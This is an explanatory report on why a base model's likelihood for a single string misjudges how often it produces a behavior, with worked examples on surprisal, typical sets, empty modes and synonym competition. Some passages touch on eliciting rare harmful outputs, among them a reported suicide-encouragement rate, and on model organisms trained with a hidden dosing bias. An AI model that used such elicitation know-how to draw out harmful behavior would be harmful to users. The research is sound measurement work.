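# Why a base model's sequence likelihood misjudges how reachable a behavior is

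## What sequence likelihood measures and what it means to reach a behavior

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on a large body of text but has had no instruction tuning (training on sample requests with good answers) or reinforcement learning (training on rewards for its outputs). Given an opening text, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. For a continuation longer than a few sentences, that probability is usually far below one in a trillion, even when the text is ordinary. Yet adding one sentence to the opening text can be enough to get output of the same kind reliably.

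The probability a model assigns to an example is an unreliable sign of how close a behavior is to what the model already does, though researchers often use it that way. Probability falls as outputs get longer, is split among different wordings of the same thing, and depends heavily on the preceding text. Making this precise requires a few definitions, above all the distinction between a string and a behavior.

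### From next tokens to whole strings

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. At each step the network computes a score for every entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A typical pair of models is Llama-2-13B, a base model, and Llama-2-13B-Chat, the same model after further training (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025, *LLM Probability Concentration*).

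The probability of a whole string follows from the chain rule, as Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out. For a context x and an output y of T tokens,

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

This product is the sequence likelihood, the probability that the model generates one exact string after a given context. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the answer's sequence likelihood is 1/64. For a complete answer, the product also includes the probability of the token that marks the end of the text.

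Products of small probabilities are awkward to handle, so people commonly take logarithms. The surprisal of an event is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, in bits. A probability of 1/64 is 6 bits, 10 bits is about one chance in 1,000, and 40 bits is about one in a trillion. Surprisals add where probabilities multiply, so the surprisal of a string is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. In data compression, this sum is the number of bits needed to send the text to a receiver who holds the same model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses data compression to study fine-tuning.

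Pretraining minimizes the average surprisal per token of the training text, which amounts to fitting the model to that text by maximum likelihood. A string with high likelihood is therefore typical of the training text, but it may not be true or useful, and Aboulalaâ warns against treating likelihood as a test of correctness.

A model can produce a string even when it gives that string a low likelihood. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any finite string can appear if a program samples from the full distribution. Many programs cut off the tail, which makes some strings impossible. Top-p sampling at 0.9, for instance, keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 90 percent of the probability. With the full distribution, the model can always produce the behavior, so the useful question is how hard it is to get.

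### A behavior is a set of outputs

When people ask whether a model will flatter a user, or write working code, or answer in the voice of a pirate, they rarely have one exact string in mind. They mean any output that counts as doing the thing. A behavior, in this sense, is a set of outputs. The behavior rate is the probability that a sampled output falls in that set. For a single context it is a plain sum, which Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, write as

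p(S) = Σ p(y), over all outputs y in the set S.

Sequence likelihood is one term of this sum. The set may contain an enormous number of strings, so the sum can be non-negligible even if each term is negligible.

The same definition appears in work on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a chosen behavior so that they can test methods for detecting it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, write Y(x) for the set of outputs that realize the behavior on a prompt x. They then draw prompts from a stated distribution and take the average of an indicator that is 1 when the model's output lies in Y(x) and 0 otherwise. The target set may change with the prompt, as it has to in one of their own cases, a model that favors low drug doses for Asian patients: which answer option counts as the biased one depends on the medical question.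 They also measure the rate on a second set of prompts with the triggering feature removed, because a model that picked the low dose for everybody would score just as high on the first set. (Their "base model" is whatever model they started from, and in one of their test suites that model is already instruction-tuned.)

A behavior's rate is thus defined only for a particular context or distribution of contexts. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun and colleagues sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 user prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B and labeled them all by simple text search. This small model has a switchable thinking mode, so it has evidently been post-trained. It mentioned goblins in about one in 42,000 responses to a question about the meaning of "get sandbagged", and in about one in 1,300 responses to a request for a scene with Godzilla and some video game characters.

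### Sampling, prompting and fine-tuning

A behavior is more reachable the less intervention it takes to make the model show it at a stated rate. Control theory uses a stricter definition. *GenCtrl* (2026) defines the reachable set of a generative model as all the outputs that some sequence of control inputs can produce from a given starting state. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, applies the idea to prompts, under the simplifying assumption that the model always emits its most probable next token. Under the control-theory definition, an output is either reachable or not, whereas reachability in this report is a matter of degree and depends on the kind of intervention.

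Repeated sampling changes neither the model nor the prompt, so the behavior rate p(S) stays the same and each hit takes 1/p(S) draws on average. That is about 1,000 draws when the surprisal of the behavior is 10 bits, and about a trillion when it is 40. Somebody also has to recognize the hit.

Prompting changes the context and leaves the parameters alone. Its main cost lies in finding the prompt, after which each further output is cheap. Base models respond to it strongly. The experiments in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) include a baseline in which a heavily optimized prompt turns pretrained models into general assistants and significantly improves their performance without any worked examples. Even a few words in the right places can do a good deal. Yang and colleagues let the base model Llama-3-70B write answers and, wherever its top choice of token had a low probability,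 had a much smaller chat model supply a single word. Most of these insertions fell near the start of the answer. They were enough to bring the big model's output into the narrow, predictable range that is characteristic of chat models. (Strictly, this is steering during generation, but the only thing it changes is the text that the model conditions on.)

Fine-tuning changes the parameters by further training on examples. It is the most powerful of these interventions, so its success is harder to interpret. The training may have brought out a behavior that the model could already produce, which is called elicitation, or it may have added a new one. Donoway and colleagues contrast elicitation with teaching and point out that the two can start from identical measured performance, since a latent ability and an absent one may look the same before training. A behavior rate near zero therefore does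 not by itself show whether the ability is latent or absent. If it is latent, a small amount of data and computation may be enough to elicit it.

A behavior can be easy to reach with one method and hard to reach with another. *PosteriorBench* requires each method to produce the behavior in at least 10 percent of outputs, which for the rarest tasks means raising the rate ten-thousandfold. In a test outside the main benchmark, Qwen3.5-0.8B directly encouraged suicide in roughly one response in 4,500 to the chosen prompt, so sampling can reach this behavior with modest effort. An explicit instruction to produce it fell short of the 10 percent threshold in every run. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a post-trained model, and training against harmful requests may well explain the failure, so the result should not be applied to base models without testing them. It does show that a behavior's rate under one prompt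 does not guarantee its rate under another.

The benchmark also distinguishes between producing a behavior and producing it in its natural form. Xun and colleagues compared each method's hits with those the original model produces unprompted, using KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to outputs of the first. System prompts needed little compute, but searching beyond about 100,000 model runs hardly improved the match. Fine-tuning on the model's own rare hits kept improving it and caught up with system prompts at about a million runs, most of which went into finding the hits. A prompt may therefore produce a behavior often enough to count as reaching it, yet give a skewed sample of the ways the model would show it.

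### Why likelihood is the usual yardstick

Researchers score single strings largely because it takes far less compute than estimating a behavior's rate by sampling. Xun and colleagues needed 50 million samples per prompt to expect about 500 hits for a behavior with a rate of one in 100,000. A sequence likelihood takes one pass of the model over an existing text. It is exact up to rounding, and it is as easy to compute for a string with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which no practical amount of sampling would turn up, as for one with a probability of a half.

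*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that a sampled output shows the target behavior, which is the behavior rate for a single prompt. As one proxy, the paper uses the probability of a specific harmful answer because it can be computed in a single forward pass, but notes that this number may not reflect how likely the model is to say something useful to an attacker.

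Likelihood is also attractive because it seems to measure how natural a text is for the model. Much work on fine-tuning data relies on this interpretation, often using perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token in bits. *InstructDiff* (2026) includes a baseline that keeps the 10% of examples with the lowest perplexity and labels them the easiest for the base model. *MixSD* (2026) hypothesizes that a model can learn tokens it already assigns high probability with minimal change to its parameters, while unlikely tokens disrupt its existing knowledge. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) calls perplexity a straightforward measure of familiarity but looks for a better one, arguing that a response can be fluent and still follow a style of reasoning unfamiliar to the model.

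Some evidence supports this reading. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) collected many answers to each of about 80,000 coding, mathematics and logic problems, filtered them for correctness, and trained each base model on the answers to which it already assigned the highest probability. The resulting models beat those trained on answers from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the strongest model in the pool, by up to 13.8 percentage points. Likelihood was a useful guide here, but only for choosing among checked answers to the same problem. The result doesn't show that a behavior is hard to reach because a particular string has a tiny probability.

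### A captain answers a question

This invented example is simple enough for every quantity in it to be known. When someone asks a base model a question, the model usually answers in a neutral voice, like that of a reference article. The behavior of interest is answering as a ship's captain. The set of answers that count includes any that a reader would recognize as a captain speaking, whatever they say about the question. The assumptions are as follows.

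- The captain is a persona, that is, a kind of speaker or author that the model can imitate. The model has no direct record of who is speaking and has to infer it from the context.
- Given the question alone, the captain has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. This is the probability that the model implicitly gives to a captain as the speaker before the first word of the answer. The neutral voice has practically all the rest.
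- Answers run to 200 tokens. Once the voice is fixed, each token has an average surprisal of 2 bits, and this holds for the captain and the neutral voice alike.
- The outputs of the two voices hardly overlap. A full answer that is likely from the captain has next to no probability in the neutral voice, and the other way round.

The prior weight is a round number not based on any measurement, but the 2 bits per token are realistic. On a story-writing task, Yang and colleagues measured a branching factor (the effective number of plausible next tokens) of 4.05 for one model before supervised fine-tuning, which corresponds to almost exactly 2 bits. Their sampling cut off the least likely tokens, so the full figure would be somewhat higher. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, reach a similar figure by a different method. They estimate that,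 if one hidden variable such as the kind of text accounts for the long-range predictability of English, less than half a bit of entropy per character can remain once that variable is known, in at least some collections. At nearly five characters per token, this is a ceiling of about 2.4 bits per token.

The example simplifies real text, where uncertainty tends to be higher at the start of an answer than later on, and voices blend into one another. But it deliberately uses the same rate for both voices. Once a captain is speaking, the captain's sentences are no less probable per token than the neutral ones, so the captain is rare only because the model assigns a low probability to a captain speaking in the first place.

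## How likelihood falls as outputs get longer

In the captain example, a neutral answer of 200 tokens has a surprisal of 200 × 2 = 400 bits. A captain's answer of the same length has a surprisal of 410 bits, with 400 from its length and 10 from the captain's low prior weight. The corresponding probabilities are about 10⁻¹²⁰ and 10⁻¹²³. Both are tiny, even though the model usually writes neutral answers, so the captain's low probability doesn't show that the model could never produce such an answer.

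### The cost of each token

Token surprisals add, so an answer of T tokens averaging h bits each has a total surprisal of hT bits. Its sequence likelihood is 2^(−hT), which falls exponentially with T. At 2 bits per token, each additional token divides the likelihood by four on average, and ten more divide it by about a million. Each factor in the chain-rule product is at most one, so adding text can never raise the likelihood, however natural the continuation.

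Likelihood falls with length even for text that a model has memorized. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, scored an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* with Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave the correct next token a probability of about 99 percent on average. At that rate, a sampled text usually departs from the original after about 100 tokens, and the chance of reproducing 1,000 tokens verbatim is about one in 23,000.

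In real text, the first few words tend to lower a sequence's likelihood more than later ones do. Yang and colleagues found that a base model may have as many as 12 plausible next tokens at the start of an answer, or about 3.6 bits of uncertainty.

### Why sampling almost never gives the most probable text

Aboulalaâ uses the example of a biased coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. The most probable sequence of flips is all heads. For 100 flips, its probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so the chance of getting one of them is 13 percent. By the law of large numbers, almost every long run has close to 90 percent heads, and the chance of a run with no tails shrinks exponentially with its length. Yoshida's doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of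 your Model* (2023), gives a sharper contrast with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. In 100 flips, the number of heads falls between 50 and 70 with a probability of about 97 percent, yet the most probable sequence is still all heads, at roughly one in 10²².

The entropy of a distribution is the average surprisal of its outcomes. For one flip of the 90 percent coin it is 0.47 bits, so a typical run of 100 flips has a surprisal of about 47 bits, while the all-heads run has only 15 bits. The typical set consists of the sequences whose surprisal is close to the entropy. It contains nearly all the probability but leaves out the all-heads run, which is the most probable sequence.

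Text behaves in the same way. Aboulalaâ imagines a model whose leading word has a probability of 0.45 at every step. A sample that takes the leading word seven times in a row has a probability of 0.45⁷, about one in 270, and over 100 words the figure is about one in 10³⁵. (The paper prints 0.0023 for seven words and one in 10³⁷ for a hundred, which correspond to a leading word at 0.42.)

The textbook theorem about typical sets does not carry over directly to text because tokens, unlike coin flips, are not independent. Its usual form also requires a stationary process, one whose statistics stay the same at every position, and Yang and colleagues point out that text generation is not stationary. Mudireddy and colleagues proved a version without this requirement, which shows that as a sampled text gets longer, its surprisal per token approaches the average entropy of the next-token distributions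 the model computed while generating it. This average serves as the entropy rate, though it can differ between texts. They checked the theorem on text sampled from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and Llama 3.1 8B, limiting each draw to the 100 most probable tokens. The surprisal per token stayed within two standard deviations of the entropy in every case they show. Yang and colleagues saw the same agreement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, where the scatter between samples shrank rapidly within the first ten tokens.

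In the captain example, the entropy rate is 2 bits per token, and the typical set contains about 2⁴⁰⁰ neutral answers, each with a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. Sampling always returns an answer, even though each one has a tiny probability.

### When the most probable output is empty

The most probable output of a model is called its mode. In 2019, as Yoshida recounts, Stahlberg and Byrne found that the mode of a translation model was an empty string for 51.8 percent of the sentences they tested. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, extended the search to larger models, including LLaMA-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. (MAP, short for maximum a posteriori, means choosing the most probable output.)

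Nobody can list every possible text, but the chain rule makes an exact search for the most likely one feasible. The program follows one partial output to its end, records the probability, then backs up and tries other branches. Since adding tokens can't raise the likelihood, it can drop any partial output that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. The search still often went hundreds of tokens deep, and Yoshida and colleagues had to devise a way to store less intermediate data so that the search would fit on a single graphics processor.

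For 70.7 percent of 1,000 instructions, LLaMA-7B's most likely output was an empty answer. The share was 16 percent for Alpaca and 7.7 percent for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to respond to users. The most likely output was also empty for 57.7 percent of inputs to a Chinese-English translation model and 28.7 percent of inputs to a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on short stories.

Empty answers were nevertheless rare. LLaMA-7B assigned them a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ (the geometric mean over the prompts), or about 13 bits, so sampling would return one about once in 9,000 attempts. But at 2 bits per token, an ordinary answer is less probable than an empty one by its seventh token. The prompts whose most likely answer was not empty were mostly factual questions with a single answer, where the alternatives are few and short.

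Researchers disagree about what causes bad modes. According to the survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), some attribute them to small errors in the model's estimates, because when even the most probable text has hardly any probability, a slight error can make almost any text the mode. Yoshida and colleagues argue that a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode too. Suppose that a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts and that a small fraction of the training examples contain one of 10 faulty texts instead. The faulty texts become the most probable outputs once their combined share exceeds 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion were faulty, a perfect model would have a faulty mode but would still write a good abstract practically every time. This also explains the translation results. The model gave the empty output a lower probability for longer sentences, but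 the empty output was the mode more often because the probability of each individual translation fell even faster. For the story model, however, Yoshida and colleagues accept that the bad modes come from errors in the model, since its fine-tuning data were much cleaner.

They also looked for the most probable output of each fixed length up to 12 tokens. In the translation and story models, these outputs were almost always fluent once they were long enough to hold a full sentence, and their likelihoods did not fall steadily with length. In a story about a girl choosing a puppy, "Kaylee picked a beagle puppy." had a surprisal of 9.4 bits, while the shorter "Kaylee cried." had 13.0. Likelihood declines exponentially with length for typical texts, but the most probable text of each length can depart from this pattern over some range of lengths, particularly when the context leaves few sensible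 options.

More recent work samples near the mode instead of searching for it. Power sampling, the method of *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), raises each complete answer's probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results to add up to one, which favors the more probable answers. With this method, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave answers to mathematics problems that had higher likelihood per token and were more often correct. So high-likelihood text need not be empty or repetitive, at least where a question has a definite answer.

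How far to sharpen toward the mode depends on the question. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, tried five exponents from 1 to 16 on 20 problems with the same model. An exponent of 2 lost the least accuracy on average compared with the best exponent for each problem, but one problem needed 16. They also prove that, for very large exponents, further sharpening helps only if the most probable correct answer has a higher likelihood than the most probable wrong one. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that an exponent of 4 made a majority vote over eight answers less accurate in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In the case they analyze in detail, the total probability of correct answers rose, but the strongest wrong answer gained even more, and the vote had relied on many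 moderately probable correct solutions.

### Dividing by length

The usual fix is to divide the surprisal by the number of tokens. Some text-generation programs do something similar when they rank candidate outputs, and perplexity is calculated from the same average. Dividing removes the effect of length, so neutral answers of 20 and 2,000 tokens both come to 2.00 bits per token.

The per-token mean also hides the 10 bits that make the captain rare. Those 10 bits separate an answer that turns up every time from one that turns up once in 1,000 attempts. But the captain's answer has a mean of 410/200 = 2.05 bits, against 2.00 for the neutral one, so the gap is only 0.05. In an answer of 2,000 tokens it would be 0.005. Ordinary variation between answers is larger. If the surprisals of individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2 bits, the mean over 200 tokens has a standard deviation of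 about 0.14, nearly three times the 0.05 gap.

An average can also hide a single improbable token. Suppose the first token of a 200-token answer has a probability of one in a million, or about 20 bits, and the other 199 are slightly more predictable than usual, at 1.9 bits each. The total is 398 bits and the mean is 1.99, so the answer looks slightly more natural than an ordinary one. Yet sampling would produce its first token only about once in a million attempts.

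Yoshida and colleagues use a more extreme case to show that dividing by length cannot eliminate bad modes. A translation model might, with a probability of one in a billion, repeat its input instead of translating it. Starting to copy adds 30 bits of surprisal and continuing adds almost none, so a 200-token copy averages 0.15 bits per token. By that average, the copy looks far more natural than a real translation at 2 bits per token.

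The same thing happens within single words. When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the first piece is usually hard to predict and the rest are easy. *Ask a Local* (2025) points out that averaging over the pieces would give a lower perplexity to models that split words more finely, so its method takes the highest value among each word's pieces. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole prompts. It compares pairs of prompts that differ in only a few decisive tokens and calculates how much of the difference in perplexity comes from those tokens, since the overall score does not show where the difference arose.

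### Comparing an answer with typical ones

A third option is to subtract the average surprisal of sampled outputs of the same length, given the same context. The table applies all three measures to the invented cases, with a typical surprisal of 2 bits per token.

| Answer | Total surprisal (bits) | Mean per token (bits) | Difference from typical (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, 200 tokens | 400 | 2.00 | 0 |
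| Neutral, 210 tokens | 420 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Captain, 200 tokens | 410 | 2.05 | +10 |
| One-in-a-million first token, then easy ones, 200 tokens | 398 | 1.99 | −2 |
| Copy of the input, 200 tokens | 30 | 0.15 | −370 |

Total surprisal is the right measure of how often the model will produce an exact string, such as a passage it has memorized. It is a poor measure of how reachable a behavior is, because five more ordinary tokens add as much surprisal as the change of speaker does. By this measure, the captain's answer is more probable than a neutral answer ten tokens longer.

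The mean reflects differences that accumulate over the whole text. If an answer were in a language the model knew poorly and every token required an extra half bit, the mean would rise from 2.00 to 2.50, well outside the normal scatter. A difference confined to a few tokens has little effect on the mean.

The captain's answers differ from a typical output by 10 bits on average, whatever their length, but a single answer varies too much to show this. With the scatter assumed above, the totals for 200-token answers have a standard deviation of about 28 bits. Averaging over 100 of the captain's answers reduces the uncertainty to just under 3 bits, which is small enough to detect the 10-bit difference.

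This measure fails on the one-in-a-million first token because the easy tokens after it offset its low probability. Mudireddy and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a text's surprisal with the entropies of the next-token distributions along it, so a run of easy tokens lowers the baseline as well. If the first token had an entropy of 2 bits, the baseline would be 380 bits and the answer would exceed it by 18 bits. That excess is still within the normal scatter for the whole text, but at the first token alone it is nine standard deviations. Finding a rare opening choice therefore requires examining the surprisals token by token. Such a choice may be easy to get around, because the model doesn't have to generate the improbable word if the prompt already contains it.

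The baseline also has to come from the same prompt. Yang, Sun and Ma show that the spread of likelihoods varies widely between problems, so the same gap can be large for one prompt and small for another. They replace an answer's likelihood with its rank among the model's answers to the same problem. Xiao and colleagues subtract the mean log-likelihood of the sampled answers and divide by the standard deviation of those log-likelihoods. Both methods compare answers of different lengths, so long answers still tend to score lower than short ones.

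An example's likelihood also depends on who wrote it. Mudireddy and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to score an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text generated by ChatGPT, and both had a surprisal several standard deviations above the baseline. Examples of a behavior written by people or by another model may therefore look atypical even when the behavior is common, because the model being tested would have worded them differently.

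## How probability is split across different wordings

If "computer" and "PC" are both correct answers to a question, a model divides its probability between them, so the likelihood of either string understates how often the model would give that answer in either wording. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* and studied it in multiple-choice tests, where it can make a wrong option score higher than the right one. The effect is much larger in long outputs, and in the captain example it accounts for 400 of the 410 bits.

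### Competition between synonyms

Researchers often test base models on multiple-choice questions by calculating the probability of each option given the question and taking the most probable one as the model's answer. In one question that Holtzman and colleagues discuss, a person wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense. But the model also gives probability to "bathtub", a far more common word that is not among the options, and this can leave "whirlpool bath" with less probability than "puddle". Similarly, when asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "U.S. of A." a lower one.

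Holtzman and colleagues proposed to compare each option with its own baseline. Their score, domain-conditional pointwise mutual information, is

PMI_DC(x, y) = log₂ P(y | x) − log₂ P(y | d),

where x is the question, y is an option and d is a short neutral text that only sets up the task. For the bathtub question, d is "? the answer is:". In bits, the score is the amount by which the question lowers the surprisal of the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "whirlpool bath" has a surprisal of 25 bits after the neutral text and 15 after the question, while "puddle" has 16 and 12. "Puddle" is the more probable answer, but the question helps "whirlpool bath" by 10 bits and "puddle" by only 4, so the new score picks the right one.

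They tested the score on 16 sets of questions from 13 datasets, including story endings, school science exams and sentiment labels. They used eight base models, from a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with no worked examples in the prompts. Depending on the model, the new score had the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5 to 87 percent of the sets. The table shows some of the largest model's results, as percentages of questions answered correctly.

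| Task | Highest probability | Highest mean per token | PMI_DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuations) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The score improves results on OpenBookQA by a very large margin but worsens them on ARC Easy and HellaSwag. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, which the score penalizes because it discounts common phrases. The wrong endings in HellaSwag were written by GPT-2 and tend to be on topic but odd in themselves. That oddness helps identify them as wrong, and subtracting the baseline removes much of this clue.

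To show that competition caused the gains, they reversed the COPA questions. In the original format, the model scores two possible causes of "the bar closed": "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the reversed format, it scores "the bar closed" after each cause, so the scored text is always the same and no synonyms can compete with it. This made the score much less sensitive to wording. Changing "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original format, but it stayed at about −12 in the reversed format.

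The accuracy figures are less convincing. The scoring methods' agreement on the reversed questions is uninformative, because they differ only in how they treat different continuations. Plain probability did better on the reversed questions, where the competition is gone, than on the originals for four of the eight models and worse for three, with an average gain of 0.7 percentage points. By comparison, PMI_DC beat plain probability on the original questions by an average of 2.9 points. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the less natural phrasing of the reversed questions. That may be right, but it leaves open how much of PMI_DC's improvement came from removing competition.

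### What the competition can and cannot explain

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, pointed out that nobody had measured the competition itself. Earlier work had inferred it from gains in accuracy, which can have other causes. They define it as the probability that goes to unlisted synonyms of the listed options:

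SFC = Σ [P(G_ℓ | x) − P(ℓ | x)], over all listed options ℓ,

where G_ℓ is the set of all strings that mean the same as option ℓ, including ℓ itself.

This quantity can't be computed in practice because nobody can list every synonym, but it has a simple upper limit. If the listed options have a total probability of 0.9, their synonyms can have at most 0.1. Competition therefore can't change the model's choice when the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", adding it would raise "puddle" only to 0.45, which is still below 0.55.

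Telling the model what the options are should therefore reduce the competition. Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the options in the prompt, either as phrases or with letters, and added up to eight worked examples. With lettered options, the model only has to produce a letter, which leaves little room for synonyms. They tested the base model GPT-3 davinci on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. When the prompt had lettered options but no examples, they could rule out any effect of competition for 1 percent of questions. One example raised that share to 88 percent, and eight raised it to 98 percent. When the prompt omitted the options, the share stayed below 5 percent even with eight examples.

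The three base models did not become more accurate when a prompt led them to put more probability on the listed options. GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B were most accurate with the prompts that led them to put the least probability on those options, and GPT-3 davinci had much the same accuracy with every prompt. On CommonsenseQA, the rank correlation between accuracy and this probability was −0.88 for curie and −0.91 for OPT 30B. It was +1.00 for FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model whose training had included that dataset.

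Accuracy depends on how the listed options rank against each other, so a prompt can raise the probability of all of them without improving accuracy much. When Wiegreffe and colleagues showed the models the MMLU options without the question, the total probability on the options rose from about zero to 67 percent on average, but accuracy rose only from 24 to 30 percent (guessing gives 25 percent). Adding the question raised the total by just 3 points and accuracy by about 12. Wiegreffe and colleagues also suspect that base models do worse when the prompt lists the options because a question alone is closer to their pretraining text.

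Part of the original claim still holds. Wiegreffe and colleagues confirmed that PMI_DC improves accuracy when the prompt doesn't show the options, and they recommend this combination for base models. Synonyms also do share probability, since probabilities sum to one. But the gains don't prove that synonyms were the problem. Low probability on the listed options shows only that the rest went to other replies, and some of these are replies such as "I don't know", as Holtzman and colleagues mention. PMI_DC may help because it discounts phrases that are common after any question.

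More recent results also suggest that accounting for different wordings does not reliably raise models' scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each option by the likelihood of its most probable paraphrase. In English, this turned 102 wrong answers into right ones and 149 right answers into wrong ones, because better phrasing also helps the wrong options. Rephrasing often changed the likelihood substantially. In a Spanish question about heredity, the log-likelihood of an option rose from −19.2 to −11.7 when "transmitted by two parents" became "from both parents". *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) tries to prevent such effects through prompt design, for instance by keeping the format consistent so that "Paris" and "PARIS" do not split the probability.

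PMI_DC is the wrong tool for measuring reachability because it cancels out the rarity that reachability depends on. If a captain is as unlikely to speak after the neutral text as after the question, the captain's 10 bits appear in both terms of the formula and drop out. The score then measures how well the answer fits the question, but not how often a captain would give it.

### From one meaning to a whole behavior

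The direct remedy is to add the probabilities up. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, define the semantic likelihood of a meaning c as

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), over all strings s that have the meaning c.

They illustrate it with invented answers to a question about the capital of France:

| Answer | Likelihood | Semantic likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | 0.9 (together with "It's Paris") |
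| It's Paris | 0.4 | 0.9 (together with "Paris") |
| London | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The three answers have an entropy of 1.36 bits when counted as separate strings, but only 0.47 bits when those with the same meaning are combined, the same as for a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. If the second answer had been "Rome", no two answers would share a meaning and the entropy would stay at 1.36 bits. Kuhn and colleagues use the entropy by meaning to predict when a model's answers are wrong, and with OPT base models it worked better than the entropy of the raw strings.

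A behavior is a broader set than a meaning. Two captains may give opposite answers to the same question and both still count. But the behavior rate is the same kind of sum, and for the captain it is easy to work out. Once the captain is speaking, a 200-token answer has a surprisal of about 400 bits, so the typical set contains about 2⁴⁰⁰ answers. Each has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ given that a captain is speaking, and of 2⁻⁴¹⁰ when the prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰ is included. Therefore

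behavior rate ≈ 2⁴⁰⁰ × 2⁻⁴¹⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰,

or roughly one sample in 1,000. The same sum for the neutral voice is 2⁴⁰⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is practically 1. Scored as single strings, the two kinds of answer have surprisals of 410 and 400 bits and look almost equally hopeless. As behaviors they have 10 and 0.

When the outputs in a set are about equally probable, the surprisal of the behavior is that of a single output minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs. Each doubling of that number therefore lowers the surprisal by one bit. Counting both "Paris" and "It's Paris" lowers it by less than a bit, from 1.0 for the likelier string to 0.15 for the meaning. For a behavior that spans many long texts, the reduction is hundreds of bits, so a correction designed for a few synonyms does not indicate its size.

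### Counting short answers and sampling long ones

If an answer is a single token, one pass of the model gives the probability of every possible answer, and adding up the probabilities of the answers that show the behavior gives the exact behavior rate. For answers of a few tokens, a program can follow the more probable branches and ignore the rest. The total probability of the answers it finds that show the behavior is a lower limit on the behavior rate, and adding all the probability it has not classified gives an upper limit.

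*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) builds this kind of accounting into a method for professional use. Before measuring, the evaluator assigns phrases to categories and keeps a separate category for everything else. In the paper's medical example, "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Rewording the prompt changes these to 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the total for urgent answers is still 0.60. Unclassified phrases have a probability of 0.05, so the true total lies between 0.60 and 0.65.

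Dixon also warns against reading the 0.60 as the probability that the patient is an urgent case. To estimate that probability, he fits a further correction on cases where the right probability is known, which gives 0.51 in his example. A behavior rate doesn't need this correction because it describes only what the model would write.

Listing answers and adding up their probabilities fails completely for long outputs. A trillion different answers in the captain's voice, each with a probability of 2⁻⁴¹⁰, would add up to only about 2⁻³⁷⁰, while the total probability of the captain's voice is 2⁻¹⁰. The alternative is to sample answers and calculate the fraction that a classifier identifies as being in the captain's voice. This estimate doesn't need the individual likelihoods, because sampling already draws each output in proportion to its probability.

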